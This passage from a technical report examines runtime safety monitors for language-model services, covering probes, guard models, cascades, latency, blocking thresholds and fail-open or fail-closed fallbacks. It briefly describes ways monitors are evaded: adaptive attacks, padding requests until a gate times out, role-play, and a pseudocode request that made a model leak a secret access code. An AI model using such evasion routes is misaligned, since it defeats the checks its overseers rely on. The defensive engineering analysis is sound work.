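| Prompt and answer length | 160-token answers | 1,000 and 1,024 tokens | 2,048–8,192 and 512 tokens |
| Measured cost | 36–102.5 ms per answer | 2.33 ms per token, or 12.4% more time per request | 0.8–2.3% fewer tokens per second |

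These figures aren't directly comparable. ADTGuard's test ran without CUDA graphs, and the model waited for the guard at every token. Wei and colleagues measured 760 requests and found nearly the same added delay per token for prompts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 0.7 seconds longer. The percentage slowdown could change a lot on a busy server with CUDA graphs, because both the model and the guard would run faster.

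PGuard slows its model less than ADTGuard does, probably because the serving software and the guards' calculations differ. Model size is not the main reason. On a 9-billion-parameter model, close to the size of ADTGuard's, one version of PGuard reduced output by 3.3 per cent before its developers optimised it and by 0.9 per cent afterwards. The largest improvement came from copying the scores to the CPU in the background, so that the GPU didn't have to wait.

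But PGuard's figures cover only the overhead of producing scores. SGLang sends each score with the generated text, and the operator's application decides what to do with it. To use PGuard as a gate that scores every 10 tokens, the application would have to hold back each token until the next score, up to nine tokens later. For the support assistant, this would delay the first words by about 225 milliseconds, much like SentGuard's buffer. ADTGuard's test includes the wait for a verdict, and the first token arrived after 127 milliseconds instead of 104.

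A per-token gate lets the answer start quickly but slows every token. A gate on chunks delays the start, but most of its later checks can run without adding noticeable delay. Customers in a chat may prefer the quick start. When an answer goes straight to another program, only the finishing time matters.

Lin and colleagues found that, with the servers fully loaded, adding a second large model as a guard raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the main model alone, while adding PGuard raised it by 2 to 4 per cent. PGuard did this without losing much accuracy. On text, its F1 score was 0.848, compared with 0.840 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters.

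### Checking beside the model or after it

A guard can also run alongside the model from the moment the request arrives. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) compares this with a check on the finished draft. Both monitors use a language model that reads text, and both are meant to keep the main model following the operator's system prompt when a user's message or a tool's output contradicts it.

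The parallel input monitor checks the conversation for such a conflict while the main model starts on its answer. If the monitor finds none, the answer goes ahead. If it finds one, the system discards the partial answer, inserts a warning after the offending message and starts again. The sequential output monitor waits for a complete draft, checks it, and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

Suppose each check takes 0.3 seconds in the support assistant. The parallel monitor finishes before the first token is ready at 0.4 seconds, so it adds no delay for customers with ordinary requests. With the sequential monitor, every customer waits 8.2 seconds for the first word, and those whose answer needs rewriting wait about 16 seconds.

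The parallel monitor misses some failures because its input doesn't include the answer. In one test, the system prompt contained a secret access code that the model must not reveal, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model wrote in its reasoning that it must leave out the access code, then included it in the pseudocode. A check on the draft answer can catch this kind of failure.

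A separate check probably helps even when it uses the same model. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B-IT a system prompt to answer only in English, then had a user ask for French. With one unrelated exchange in between, the model obeyed the system prompt 61.7 per cent of the time, and with eight it never did. When asked directly, it still recognised both the conflict and the faulty answer almost every time. Across three models, the strongest monitor cut violations of formatting and similar rules by 81 to 99 per cent. The benefit was smaller against attackers who adapted to the monitor. On GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86 per cent for fixed attacks and 45 per cent for adaptive ones.

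A system can safely run ahead of the monitor's verdict only if it can discard the result. It can delete text it hasn't shown the user, but it can't cancel a refund that has reached the customer's bank. An assistant with a parallel monitor should therefore wait for the verdict before taking any action it can't undo. The parallel check also uses computing power on every request.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap check on every case and a costlier check only on the cases that the cheap one flags. If the checks take times *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the cheap check flags a share *f* of the cases, then

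average time per case = *t*₁ + *f* × *t*₂

If a probe checks every case in 2 milliseconds and passes the 5 per cent it flags to a language model that takes 500 milliseconds, the average delay is 27 milliseconds. If the language model checked every case without the probe, the average would be 500 milliseconds.

Activation probes suit the first stage because they add little computation. Lin and colleagues review three examples of this two-stage design. The earliest, by McKenzie and colleagues (2025), uses a probe to detect high-stakes conversations and sends a fixed fraction of traffic to a judge that needs more computation. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini (January 2026) score individual tokens and send less than 10 per cent of traffic to the second stage. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's probes flag traffic for a larger classifier, which judges the exchange.

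Sending a fixed fraction of responses to the judge keeps its workload predictable, but harmful responses can go unreviewed during an attack. If the support assistant's judge can review 5,000 responses a day and attackers produce 8,000 harmful ones, at least 3,000 go unreviewed. If the judge instead reviews every response whose probe score crosses a fixed threshold, the number of reviews rises during an attack, so the operator needs spare capacity.

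Anthropic's probes also smooth their scores over a sliding window of tokens, which reduces the effect of a single odd word. Suppose a probe's raw scores on four tokens are −2, −1, 6 and −1, and the limit is 2. The third token on its own would trigger a review, but the average of the four is 0.5, which is below the limit. Four scores of 3 would average 3 and trigger a review. But the average takes a few tokens to rise, so more text may go out before the alarm unless a buffer holds it back.

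PGuard's developers tested their own cascade, with PGuard as the first stage and an 8-billion-parameter guard that reasons before it decides as the second. PGuard flagged 0.215 per cent of responses to Alpaca, a set of simple and mostly harmless instructions, so the second guard could skip the other 99.8 per cent. Its review reduced the share of blocked responses to 0.056 per cent, so fewer users received a needless refusal.

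Real conversations would probably trigger more reviews. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, different versions of PGuard flagged between 4.4 and 5.4 per cent of responses that Lin and colleagues treated as harmless. At 5 per cent, the cascade would still skip the second guard for 95 per cent of responses, but the support assistant would send that guard about 5,000 responses a day instead of about 215.

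The first stage limits how many harmful cases a cascade can catch, because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. If the probe catches 95 per cent of harmful cases and the judge confirms 90 per cent of those, the cascade catches 85.5 per cent overall. In the PGuard cascade's test on jailbreak prompts, the second guard reduced false alarms, but the share of harmful cases caught stayed at 95.16 per cent. The reduction was small, and the reported percentages would fit a test with 62 harmful cases in which false alarms fell from three to one.

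An oversensitive first stage misses fewer cases, and the second stage can clear the extra false alarms. Random reviews of what the first stage lets through, like OpenAI's, show what it misses. A probe that does well on known jailbreaks may still fail against a new one. Lin and colleagues say their fixed test sets don't show how well PGuard would work against attackers who adapt over several messages, and suggest elaborate role-play might get past it.

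A cascade also concentrates the delay on a few users. In the example with a 500-millisecond judge, 95 per cent of users wait 2 milliseconds and the other 5 per cent wait 502. If generation continues into a hidden buffer during the review, a user whose answer is cleared sees a half-second pause and then about 20 tokens at once. Many users won't notice a pause late in an answer because they are still reading earlier text. They are more likely to notice one at the start of an answer or before a tool call, when they have nothing else to look at.

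### The slowest 1 per cent

The average also hides checks that are slow for reasons unrelated to the content. Pal and colleagues measured the delay of a single call to Uber's guard at different levels of traffic. The guard reads text and is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token.

| Calls per second | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
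|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 19 ms | about 57 ms | 77 ms |
| 50 | about 25 ms | about 61 ms | 104 ms |

With ten times the traffic, the median delay rose by about 6 milliseconds and the 99th percentile by 27. Calls arrive at irregular intervals, so even a server with spare capacity sometimes receives several at once, and the last has to wait for the others. The GPU in this test was never more than 65 per cent busy.

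The guard is fast partly because it answers with a single token, so almost all the work is processing the input (prefill). About 93 per cent of that input is a fixed set of instructions, for which the server can reuse stored results. Inputs that are too long, about 2.1 per cent of production traffic, are rejected before they reach the GPU. The measurements come from one GPU with a limit of 4,096 tokens per input, and they exclude delays from the network and the rest of the application. In Uber's model-selection tests, the same model had a median latency of 95 milliseconds, so the serving set-up can affect the delay as much as the choice of guard does.

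As with slow responses, a request is more likely to meet a slow check when it passes through more checks. If each check independently has a 1 per cent chance of being slow, the chance of meeting at least one slow check in *n* checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Checks | Example | Chance of at least one slow check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One request and one response | 2% |
| 20 | Ten messages with two checks each, or 20 tool calls | 18% |
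| 30 | A 300-token answer in chunks of 10 | 26% |
| 300 | A 300-token answer checked at every token | 95% |

A gate with a 99th percentile of 2 seconds would delay nearly one in five of the 20-call agents by at least 2 seconds, even if its median were only 10 milliseconds. In practice, slow checks tend to cluster when a server is overloaded, so fewer users are affected than the table suggests, but some of them get several slow checks in a row.

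Users don't notice a moderately slow check if it runs while the model writes the next chunk. The support assistant takes 250 milliseconds to write a chunk of 10 tokens, so a 104-millisecond check finishes before the next chunk is ready. A 2-second check stops the customer's text for about 1.75 seconds while the model's output collects in a buffer. The guard could then catch up by checking all the waiting text at once instead of sentence by sentence. A gate before a tool call has no overlap, so the same 2-second check delays the action by the full 2 seconds.

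Operators can shorten the slowest checks by keeping more capacity free, limiting input length and running the guard close to the main model, but they can't eliminate slow checks entirely. At 50 calls a second, Uber's guard would handle 4.3 million calls a day. With a maximum wait of 100 milliseconds, more than 43,000 of those calls would time out without a verdict.

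## When should a signal raise an alarm, and when should it block?

An in-path gate delays every answer it checks and blocks some harmless ones, so it has to prevent enough harm to make up for both. An alarm avoids both problems, but someone has to deal with the harm afterwards. For a signal about a single response, the choice depends on how common harm is, how accurate the signal is and how much of the harm people could undo after an alarm. Drift signals are better suited to alarms, because they can't show which response to block.

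### What to do about a drift alarm

When the refund feature fires in 6,000 of the support assistant's responses in a day instead of the usual 4,000, the comparison can't identify the extra 2,000. If the operator blocked every response in which the feature fired, about two-thirds of the blocked responses would be part of the usual 4,000.

A drift alarm can still justify an action that affects the whole service or one slice of it.

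| Action | When it makes sense | Cost if nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | After any alarm | Staff time |
| Tighten a gate's threshold | The changed features relate to the risk that the gate checks for | More blocked harmless responses |
| Route a slice of traffic elsewhere | The change affects only one server type, language or channel | Extra load on the other servers |
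| Roll back a release | The fixed test prompts moved too, and the change began with the release | Loss of the release's improvements |

Rerouting is a good candidate for automation, since it is easy to reverse and customers may not notice it.

A probe that scores each response can support either an alarm or a gate. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* describes a small classifier that reads SAE features and labels the topic of each token as the model writes it. The shop could use such a classifier to cut off answers that turn to legal advice, or only to count them. The paper also mentions that Rakuten, an online retailer, had earlier used probes on SAE features to flag personal data in production.

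### The blocking rule

Let *p* be the probability that a response is harmful, given everything the gate can measure. Blocking a harmless response costs C_block, for instance because the customer phones the shop instead. Releasing a harmful one costs C_harm. Then

expected cost of blocking = (1 − *p*) × C_block

expected cost of releasing = *p* × C_harm

Blocking is cheaper when *p* × C_harm is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_block, which rearranges to

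*p* > C_block / (C_block + C_harm)

Suppose a needless block costs the shop $2 and a harmful response costs it $198. The limit is then 2/(2 + 198), or 1 per cent, so the gate should block a response with a 2 per cent chance of being harmful, even though it is very likely fine.

This assumes that blocking a harmful response costs nothing. If that also costs $2, because the customer still has no answer, the limit changes only slightly, to 2/198.

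The rule also assumes that nobody can do anything about the harm later. If acting afterwards would still avert a share *r* of it, releasing the response costs only (1 − *r*) × C_harm, and the limit rises to

*p* > C_block / (C_block + (1 − *r*) × C_harm)

| Share of harm that a later remedy averts | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
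| All | Never block |

The value of *r* depends on the type of harm and on how quickly someone responds. A correction ten minutes later may avert nearly all the harm if the assistant gave the wrong opening hours, but it averts almost none if the assistant gave a customer's home address to a stranger.

A gate also delays every response, including those it releases. This delay matters when the operator is deciding whether to have a gate, but not when a particular response might be blocked, because the wait is over by then. Microsoft estimates that the guardrails on Foundry, its AI platform, add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. With one check on the prompt and one on the answer, the support assistant's customers would wait a combined three to six extra hours a day.

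### Turning a probe score into a probability

The rule needs a probability, but a probe's score usually isn't the probability of harm in live traffic. Developers often train probes on sets in which about half the examples are harmful. If such a probe is well calibrated, a score of 0.9 means that harm is nine times as likely as no harm in a similar balanced set. In live traffic, the operator has to multiply those odds by the odds of harm before seeing the score:

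odds in live traffic = score / (1 − score) × harmful responses / harmless responses

If 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, a score of 0.9 gives odds of harm of 9 × 1/9,999, a probability of about 0.09 per cent. That is far below the 1 per cent limit, so the gate should release the response. It should block only when the score reaches about 0.99.

The formula also shows how far to tighten a gate after a drift alarm. If harmful responses have become ten times as common, at 1 in 1,000, the cut-off should fall from 0.99 to 0.91. The alarm doesn't measure the new rate of harm, so someone has to estimate it by reading responses. If the alarm followed an update to the model, the operator also has to check that the probe still works, since Duan found that fine-tuning often harms probes.

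### When harm is rare

Suppose 10 of the support assistant's 100,000 daily responses are harmful, and a probe flags 90 per cent of them (its recall). The table compares two false-positive rates, using the same costs as before. The gate blocks every response the probe flags, while the alarm sends them to a reviewer, whose time costs $0.40 per response. The amounts are daily gains or losses compared with having neither, excluding delay and the cost of running the probe.

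| | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless responses flagged | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of flagged responses that are harmful | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Gate | loses $218 | gains $1,582 |
| Alarm, if a later remedy averts 90% of the harm | gains $1,200 | gains $1,560 |
| Alarm, if a later remedy averts 10% of the harm | loses $225 | gains $135 |

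At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the gate blocks more than 100 harmless responses for each harmful one. At 0.1 per cent, the gate is clearly worth having if a later remedy would prevent little of the harm. If a later remedy would prevent 90 per cent of the harm, the gate is worth only $22 a day more than the alarm, and a delay that costs more than about 0.02 cents per response would cancel that advantage.

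A gate can be profitable overall but lose money on responses that score just above its threshold, because these are much less likely to be harmful than the highest-scoring ones. The operator should check these borderline responses separately to see whether the threshold is too low.

Published guards don't always reach such low rates on real conversations. PGuard's rate on WildChat is about 5 per cent. At that rate, a gate without a second check would block about 5,000 of the support assistant's harmless responses a day to catch at most ten harmful ones.

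Confirming a low false-positive rate also takes a large test. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the operator needs to test about 3,000 harmless responses and get no false flags.

### A cost estimate for an SAE monitor

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured the overhead of monitoring with SAE features. The experiment used GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name.

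In the imagined application, a model drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. The monitor holds each draft it flags until a senior agent has reviewed it, so it works as a gate with a human reviewer behind it. Munigety assumed that:

- 2 per cent of queries lead to such an error;
- an error that reaches the customer costs $50;
- reviewing a correct draft costs $0.42, or about 30 seconds of an agent's time;
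- 30 per cent of the traffic differs from the prompts used to train the SAE, half through new vocabulary and half through rewording.

With *e* as the error rate, the expected cost per query is

*e* × (1 − recall) × $50 + (1 − *e*) × false-positive rate × $0.42

Without a monitor, 1,000 queries contain 20 errors and cost $1,000. With the best threshold, the monitor caught 99 per cent of its target cases, its false-positive rate rounded to zero, and the expected cost fell to $8.96. The same set-up remained the cheapest at error rates from 0.5 to 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, holding any draft flagged by either the SAE monitor or a simple hand-written sentence parser was cheaper.

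False positives barely affect this result, because each one takes only 30 seconds of work. In a separate test, the false-positive rate rose from 1 per cent on familiar prompts to 3 per cent with new vocabulary and 4 per cent with rewording. At 4 per cent, false flags would cost about $16 per 1,000 queries. But if errors occurred in 1 query in 10,000, they would cost just $5 per 1,000 queries, so the monitor would cost more than it could save.

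The $8.96 leaves out some costs. Reviewing the correctly flagged drafts would add about $8. If the agents overlooked one in ten of the errors in those drafts, that would add another $99, far more than the monitor's own mistakes cost.

A more serious problem is that the monitor may not detect errors at all. In the paper's calibration tests, the positive cases were prompts whose right answer was a particular name, and the negative cases were prompts without that name. A feature that passes this test shows which name the model is about to write, but not whether that name is wrong. GPT-2 small also answered every prompt correctly in the initial test of the task, so there were no errors to catch. The experiment is therefore useful mainly as an example of the calculation. Munigety says that the amounts may not apply to a real service and that operators should use their own.

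### What the platforms offer

Customers can choose between holding text back until it has been checked and checking it as it goes out in OpenAI's Guardrails library (*Streaming vs Blocking*), Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service (*Content filtering*) and Amazon Bedrock (*Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*). These filters check text rather than activations, but the same choice applies to activation monitors.

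| Service | Default | Faster option | Drawback of the faster option |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | Shows the answer only after all checks finish | Checks the prompt first, then streams the answer while checking it | Harmful text may appear briefly |
| Azure OpenAI | Collects text in a buffer and releases it in checked chunks | Sends each token immediately and checks in the background | The warning may come about 1,000 characters after the harmful text |
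| Amazon Bedrock | Checks each chunk before releasing it | Sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones after a detection | Can't mask sensitive information |

All three services block by default. The faster options are a compromise between an alarm and a gate, since they can stop the rest of an answer but can't take back what the user has already read. The support assistant takes around six seconds to write 1,000 characters, at about four characters per token. If the first sentence contained a violation, most of a 300-token answer could be on the screen before the stream stopped.

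In November 2023, Microsoft limited this option to approved customers because some harmful text might get through (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). Microsoft later opened it to all Azure OpenAI customers, according to its *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*.

Some developers may switch to the faster option without thinking of it as a safety decision. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, lists it as a user-reported fix for slow, uneven streaming.

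Operators can also trade speed against safety by changing the chunk size. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of one check every 50 characters for its agents. A 1,200-character answer would need 24 checks at that setting and 6 at 200 characters, but each 200-character chunk would take four times as long to fill.

### Starting with an alarm and adding blocks

Network security engineers faced the same choice long before language models existed. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* distinguishes passive sensors, which read a copy of the network traffic, from inline sensors, which the traffic has to pass through. Engineers use inline sensors mainly to block attacks, but passive sensors are more common.

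NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) explains that administrators of these systems can usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert. The shop could likewise block answers that contain another customer's card number but only raise an alarm about rude ones.

They can also start with blocking turned off. Enterprise Networking Planet's *Network Intrusion Prevention Buyer's Guide* cites an estimate from the research firm Gartner that companies first install 25 per cent of their inline systems this way. These companies then watch what the system detects, adjust its rules and turn on more blocking over time. The guide is undated and doesn't explain how Gartner reached its figure, but the approach carries over well to AI systems.

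Amazon offers a similar detect mode, which reports what a guardrail detects without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends using this mode to find false positives and missed cases before turning on blocking.

False positives are the easier of the two to measure. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the support assistant's probe flags about 109 responses a day, which one person could read in less than an hour at 30 seconds each. At 1 per cent, reading them would take a full working day.

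Missed cases are much harder to find. The probe in the example misses one harmful response among the nearly 99,000 responses it doesn't flag each day, so a reviewer who read a random 1,000 of them every day would find a missed case about every 100 days. The operator can estimate recall faster with a set of known harmful examples, though these may be easier to detect than those in real traffic. A trial without blocking also can't show how people will react to a block, for example by rewording a harmful request until it gets through.

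### The case for alarms

A filter with a low average false-positive rate can still make repeated mistakes for a business whose ordinary work involves violence, medicine or crime. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes an assistant that searches a forensic engineering firm's case files. When staff looked for forklift accidents, the factual descriptions of injuries triggered the violence filter and the response failed. An alarm would also have been wrong, but the staff would have received their results.

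An alarm also gives the operator time for a better check. *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* (hamel.dev) recommends keeping checks inside the request path fast, simple and limited to clear-cut failures, because teams treat a false positive there as a fault in the product. It recommends slower checks after the response for qualities such as factual accuracy, which simple rules can't measure. A later check can also use evidence that didn't exist when the answer went out, such as a customer's reply that the parcel never arrived.

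These arguments are strongest for the support assistant's everyday mistakes, which are mostly easy to correct. The arguments also depend on someone reading the alarms and acting on them in time. With 1,000 false alarms a day, reviewers may stop looking closely, and they will then prevent a much smaller share of the harm than the operator assumed.

### The case for gates

Some harm can't be undone, and only a gate can prevent the first instance of it. Harm can also build up faster than people can respond. If someone finds a way to make the assistant reveal addresses and sends one such request a second, a monitor with a 30-minute delay, like the one OpenAI uses for its coding agents, would raise its first alarm only after 1,800 disclosures.

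The case for blocking is especially strong when a model takes actions. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, customers using a model by itself can choose to annotate a detected risk or block it, but for agents Microsoft offers only blocking. The platform can check the user's message, the agent's proposed tool calls, the tools' replies and the final answer. These agent features are still in preview, and Microsoft doesn't explain why it left out the annotate-only option.

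A gate on actions can also use a different limit for each action, because the software can often calculate what a mistake would cost. If the shop can't recover a wrong refund and a needless block costs $2, the gate should block a $10 refund when the probability of error exceeds 17 per cent. For a $500 refund, the limit is 0.4 per cent.

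## What happens when a gate blocks or fails?

Every in-path gate needs a fallback for answers it doesn't clear. The right fallback depends on why, because a flag is evidence of harm, while a timeout gives no evidence either way.

| Event | What the operator learns about the answer | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The gate flags the answer | Harm is more likely than usual | A fallback that removes the suspected harm |
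| The gate replies too late | Little, unless harmful requests take longer to check | The same check on another server |
| The gate breaks | Nothing, and the next answers will probably lack a verdict too | A simpler check, while an engineer repairs the gate |
| The fallback is unavailable | Nothing new | A fixed message that needs no model |

A gate can also break without crashing. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 popular open-source agents. One of them, the research assistant STORM, asks a language model whether a user's topic is appropriate. STORM rejects the topic if the reply starts with "No" or the call crashes, but approves it if the model writes a lower-case "no" or declines to judge. An operator who tested this gate only by switching the model off would miss this fault.

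### What each fallback costs

| Fallback | Cost to the customer | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No answer | The customer may reword a harmful request until it gets through |
| Stop and withdraw a partly shown answer | A confusing half-answer | Whatever the customer has already read |
| Regenerate | About 8 more seconds for a full answer | The new answer may have the same fault |
| Route to another model | Often a weaker answer | Whatever the other model can still do |
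| Remove tool access | An explanation of the refund, but no refund | Harmful text |
| Hold for human review | Minutes or hours of waiting | Mistakes by the reviewer |
| Return to an earlier model version | Loss of recent improvements, for everyone | Faults that the earlier version had |

Regenerating an answer makes sense only after a block, because a timeout doesn't indicate that the answer was bad. The gate should check each new answer too, and the operator should limit the number of attempts. If a request always leads to a harmful answer and the gate catches 90 per cent of them, the chance that one gets through is 10 per cent with one attempt and 27 per cent with three.

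Rolling back to an earlier version of the model suits a lasting fault, such as an update that has made the gate's probes unreliable. The operator also has to restore that version's probes, SAE and baseline.

Human review works for small numbers of held answers. At 30 seconds each, 500 take about four hours to read. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes that when a review misses its deadline, the request should be delayed or stopped, never approved automatically. An approval also lapses if the facts behind it change. If a customer asks for a different refund while the first request is waiting, the reviewer has to look again.

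### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

A gate can cause harm by stopping a task partway through. Suppose a customer wants to swap a kettle for a cheaper one, so the support assistant has to cancel the old order, place a new one and refund the difference. If the gate blocks the new order after the old one is cancelled, the customer has no kettle coming and no refund.

The operator can avoid this by checking the whole plan before the first step that changes anything, or by preparing a way to undo each step. If the connection times out just after the assistant sends a refund, the assistant may not receive confirmation even if the refund went through. Giving each refund a unique number lets the payment system reject a duplicate when the assistant tries again.

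Some actions should stay available even when the gate doesn't work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by language models. The gate rejects ordinary actions if any of its checks fails, but the operator can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. For the support assistant, these might be restoring a cancelled order and passing the conversation to staff.

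### Fail open or fail closed

When a gate returns no result, the system can fail open, which lets the answer through unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security system for language models, fails closed by default, putting security before availability. Failing closed would usually be more expensive for the support assistant.

Suppose 0.5 per cent of the gate's checks time out, and 1 response in 10,000 is harmful. If the gate fails closed, it refuses 500 responses a day. If it fails open, it releases those 500 unchecked, including an expected 0.05 harmful responses a day, or one every 20 days on average. The table uses the earlier costs of $2 for a needless block and $198 for a harmful response.

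| Situation | Harmless responses without a verdict | Harmful responses without a verdict | Cost of failing closed | Cost of failing open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random timeouts, one day | 500 | 0.05 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Outage of one average hour | 4,166 | 0.42 | $8,300 | $80 |
| Harmful requests 100 times as likely to time out, one day | 500 | 5 | $1,000 | $990 |
| One-hour outage with one successful attack a second | 4,166 | 3,600 | $8,300 | $713,000 |

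Under the blocking rule, failing closed is cheaper only if more than 1 per cent of the unchecked responses are harmful. An outage multiplies both costs by the same factor, so it doesn't change the choice by itself. But a customer refused because of an occasional timeout can usually get an answer by trying again, while every attempt fails during an outage, so $2 per refusal may be too low for an outage. Attackers may also notice that the gate is down, and if they obtain more than about 42 harmful responses in the hour, failing closed becomes cheaper.

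Timeouts may not be random either. Long inputs take longer to check, and some guards, such as Uber's, don't accept them, so an attacker can pad a request until the gate returns no verdict. If harmful requests are 100 times as likely to time out as harmless ones, half of them escape the gate and the two policies are almost equally bad overall. An attacker who could cause a timeout every time could always get past a gate that fails open.

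In a cascade, a timeout in the second check is more serious because the first check has already flagged the response. With the earlier probe at its lower false-positive rate, 8.3 per cent of flagged responses are harmful. If the second check times out, the system should fail closed and block the response.

The operator can reduce missing verdicts by sending a late check to a second server. If the two servers time out independently, only 2 or 3 responses a day remain unchecked instead of 500, though customers whose checks are sent again wait longer. The operator can also use a different policy for each type of action. If 2 per cent of responses involve a refund, the shop could hold about 83 refunds during an average one-hour outage and let the other 4,083 responses go out.

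Failing closed protects only against harm the gate would have detected. Zabolotnii tested a rule that blocks an action if any mandatory check fails or gives no result, using made-up cases of a coding agent writing files. On 124 cases written by another company's model, the rule let through 35 of the 79 actions it should have blocked, because no check covered the problem.

### How OpenAI treats flagged requests

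In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. The checks initially applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to switch to judging individual requests in most cases. Security professionals who lost access to the newer model could regain it by joining the Trusted Access programme.

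API logs showed which model had answered, and a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice. OpenAI said its other products would soon display one too. Until then, some users may have received GPT-5.2's answers without seeing a notice.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a system that instead holds the response while it runs an additional check, then either continues or tells the user that it can't show the content. While waiting, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says this control won't switch models silently. After several risky requests, the additional checks may run on everything a user sends to the larger GPT-5.6 models, including harmless requests.

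OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. It also describes a monitor that checks GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If the monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT or Codex users may be asked to review the action, but on the API the task stops. A company that runs long tasks through the API therefore has to plan for interruptions, including those from false positives.

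OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends that developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions review every tool call and fail closed when review is unavailable. According to the same page, suspicious activity by one user can temporarily cut off a whole customer company if the company doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user.

### What "with fallback" means for Anthropic's models

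Anthropic runs safety classifiers alongside its newer Claude models. "With fallback" means that when a classifier blocks a request, another Claude model answers it. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Reason for the block | Model that takes over |
|---|---|---|
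| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Biology or chemistry | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology, or developing frontier language models | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Extracting the model's internal reasoning | None |

The classifiers check all of the model's input, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a switch to a fallback model. In Anthropic's apps, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and can choose to pause the conversation instead. On the API, developers receive a refusal unless they have turned fallback on.

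Anthropic hasn't always told users when a safeguard intervened. According to WinBuzzer (2026), it apologised in June for Fable 5 safeguards that had altered answers to suspected distillation requests, which are used to collect a model's outputs and train another model to copy it. Tech Jacks Solutions instead describes a silent switch to Opus 4.8 that also affected requests about AI development. Both report that the switch is now visible. Researchers had objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations.

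Even when a switch to a fallback model is visible, it affects how to interpret an evaluation. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, lets researchers specify fallback models for a test. The resulting score measures a combination of models, so it may be a poor measure of how the first model would have done alone.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that the API's fallback covers only one of the four events, a classifier block. If the requested model is overloaded or returns an error, the developer receives that error and has to handle it. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer receives the original refusal, with the name of a model to try directly.

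The rules for partly written answers matter most for agents. When a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already written but doesn't receive any tool calls made before the interruption. If one of those calls had already led an application to issue a refund, the fallback model could request the refund again. Anthropic also warns that the fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside an agent's tools, so it has to be set separately for each of those calls.

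### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, for aircraft and other machines. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches control between it and a simple, trusted backup. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct and a slow one that has been proven correct.

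1. The fast program sorts the list. A small proven program stops it from adding, deleting or changing any items.
2. The same small program checks whether the result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list.
3. If the result is wrong, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is, as long as the slow program is ready in time and faults in the fast program can't damage the slow one.

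A moving machine also needs the monitor to switch before it is too late. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose simple controller only brakes. From speed *v*, with maximum braking *a*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the rover needs 2 metres to stop. Suppose an obstacle is 2.5 metres away and the complex controller's next command would hold that speed for another half second. That would leave only 1.5 metres, so the monitor has to hand control to the simple controller now. The simple controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can still keep the machine safe.

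The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. It has a normal flight controller and a simpler, less capable one based on the older Boeing 747's. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the monitor can also read a neural network's internal activations. Their tests on a pendulum and a rover relied on the physical state instead. They ran the neural network and the safety functions in separate parts of the same computer, so that a crash or missed deadline in one wouldn't stop the other.

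### Where the analogy fails for language models

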